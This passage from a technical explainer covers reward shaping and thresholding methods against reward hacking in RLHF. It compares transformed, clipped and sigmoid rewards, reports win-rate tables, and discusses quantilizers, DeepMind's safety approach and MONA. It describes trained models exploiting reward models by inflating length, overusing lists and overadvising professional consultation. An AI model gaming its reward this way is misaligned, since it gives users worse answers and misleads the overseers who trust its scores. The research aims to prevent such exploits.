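A developer can also change the reward so that each increase in score adds less to it. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived such a reward by defining an output as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output that scores r has probability σ(r − r_ref) of being good, where r_ref is the reference answer's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). They use the logarithm of this probability as the training reward.

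Below the reference score, the new reward rises almost in a straight line with the old one. Above it, the new reward soon levels off. With a KL penalty of weight β, the exact solution multiplies each output's base probability by

σ(r − r_ref)^(1/β).

When β = 1, this is the base-weighted rule with a probability of acceptance instead of a yes-or-no decision. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Compared with the base model, training on the original scores multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

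This soft threshold still leaves an incentive for higher scores. With β = 0.001, the probability of the second answer relative to the first increases by a factor of about 8,500. A flat reward would leave that ratio unchanged at any β.

The transformation also helps when developers add up several rewards. For example, one answer might have a 90% chance of being good on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The original scores add up to the same total for both answers. The transformed sum favors the first answer because it reflects the probability of being good on both, which is 1.8 times as high for that answer.

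Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness with a 220-million-parameter reward model, and used larger models to judge the responses. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance from the base model. It also reduced two behaviors that the reward model scored too highly, formatting answers as lists and advising users to consult a professional.

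The results depended on where the reference score was set. For helpfulness, it was set separately for each prompt, at the score reached by the top 15% of the base model's outputs. Using the same reference for all prompts did worse than leaving the scores unchanged. If the reference is too low, the adjusted score levels off before the model has learned much, and if it is too high, the adjustment has almost no effect.

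*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* tested this reward in a harsher setting, training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for one pass over the data. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, adjusted for length, with 50% meaning no change. The starting model's answers averaged 899 in length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
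|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' reward | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| S-shaped curve centered on a reference answer | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The reward used by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues avoided the complete collapse but left the model slightly worse than before training. One possible reason is that, unlike the S-shaped curve, which has limits at both ends, the reward's logarithm has no lower limit, so very bad answers still receive extreme rewards.

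In the same study, capping scores at 5.0 reduced hacking, whereas clipping them around their running mean failed. The running-mean ceiling rises with the model's scores, so its failure fits the earlier account of moving thresholds. But rescaling by the running minimum and maximum, which also move, worked well, so movement can't fully explain the failure.

The closest test of a hard threshold used a steep curve that gave about 5% of the full reward to answers two points above the reference and 95% to answers four points above it. The model learned slowly at first, then began to exploit the reward model. This is evidence against a threshold set so far above ordinary scores that few honest answers pass, but weaker evidence about a moderate one.

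The S-shaped curve also made less difference with GRPO, which doesn't need a separate network to predict rewards. The paper suggests that much of the benefit came from making rewards easier for this network to predict. Part of the gain may therefore have little to do with resisting exploits.

### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers satisficers and quantilizers and expects neither to be worth using. It accepts the intuition behind them, that finding an exploit takes more optimization than finding the intended behavior. But it argues that weaker optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and so would reduce performance too much. It also notes that researchers have not tested most such methods on frontier systems, so this conclusion is a prediction.

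*MONA* (2025) raises a related concern about the training method it describes, which rewards an agent for steps an overseer approves of and not for their distant consequences. Agents trained this way won't learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, but they also won't learn incomprehensible strategies "that happen to be very good." The paper says the balance depends on how much is at stake on each side, and it doesn't recommend the method for the systems of its time, whose risks it considered limited.

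The size of the loss from a threshold depends on how well the top scores reflect true reward. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The table gives the average true reward when the reward model is perfect and when its scores include an independent error with the same spread as the true reward.

| Reward model | Quantilizer, top 10% | Quantilizer, top 0.1% | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
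| Perfect | 1.75 | 3.37 | 3.24 |
| Half error | 1.24 | 2.38 | 2.29 |

Sampling from the top 10% yields about 1.5 standard deviations less true reward than best-of-1,000 when the scores are perfect, and about 1.05 less when error makes up half of their variance. In the three-class example, this quantilizer does better, with a true reward of 0.79 compared with 0.29 for best-of-1,000.

The middle column shows that performance falls because the quantilizer accepts a broad slice of answers, not because of its flat shape. A quantilizer that samples from the top 0.1% does slightly better than best-of-1,000. A developer can narrow the slice as evidence about the reward model improves. Applying the rule to complete answers also leaves the base model free to reason as hard as it can within each one. DeepMind's objection is stronger for an agent on a long task, because the developer may not be able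 to afford enough complete runs.

The evidence so far suggests that the effect of ignoring the ranking above the threshold varies by task. Ignoring it would have done no harm in the safety experiment described earlier, where higher scores above the threshold did not mean safer responses, but it could have made responses worse in the rubric experiments. A developer can check a given task by having people grade accepted outputs with scores just above the threshold and accepted outputs with the top scores. If the two groups are equally good, the flat rule loses nothing by ignoring the ranking.
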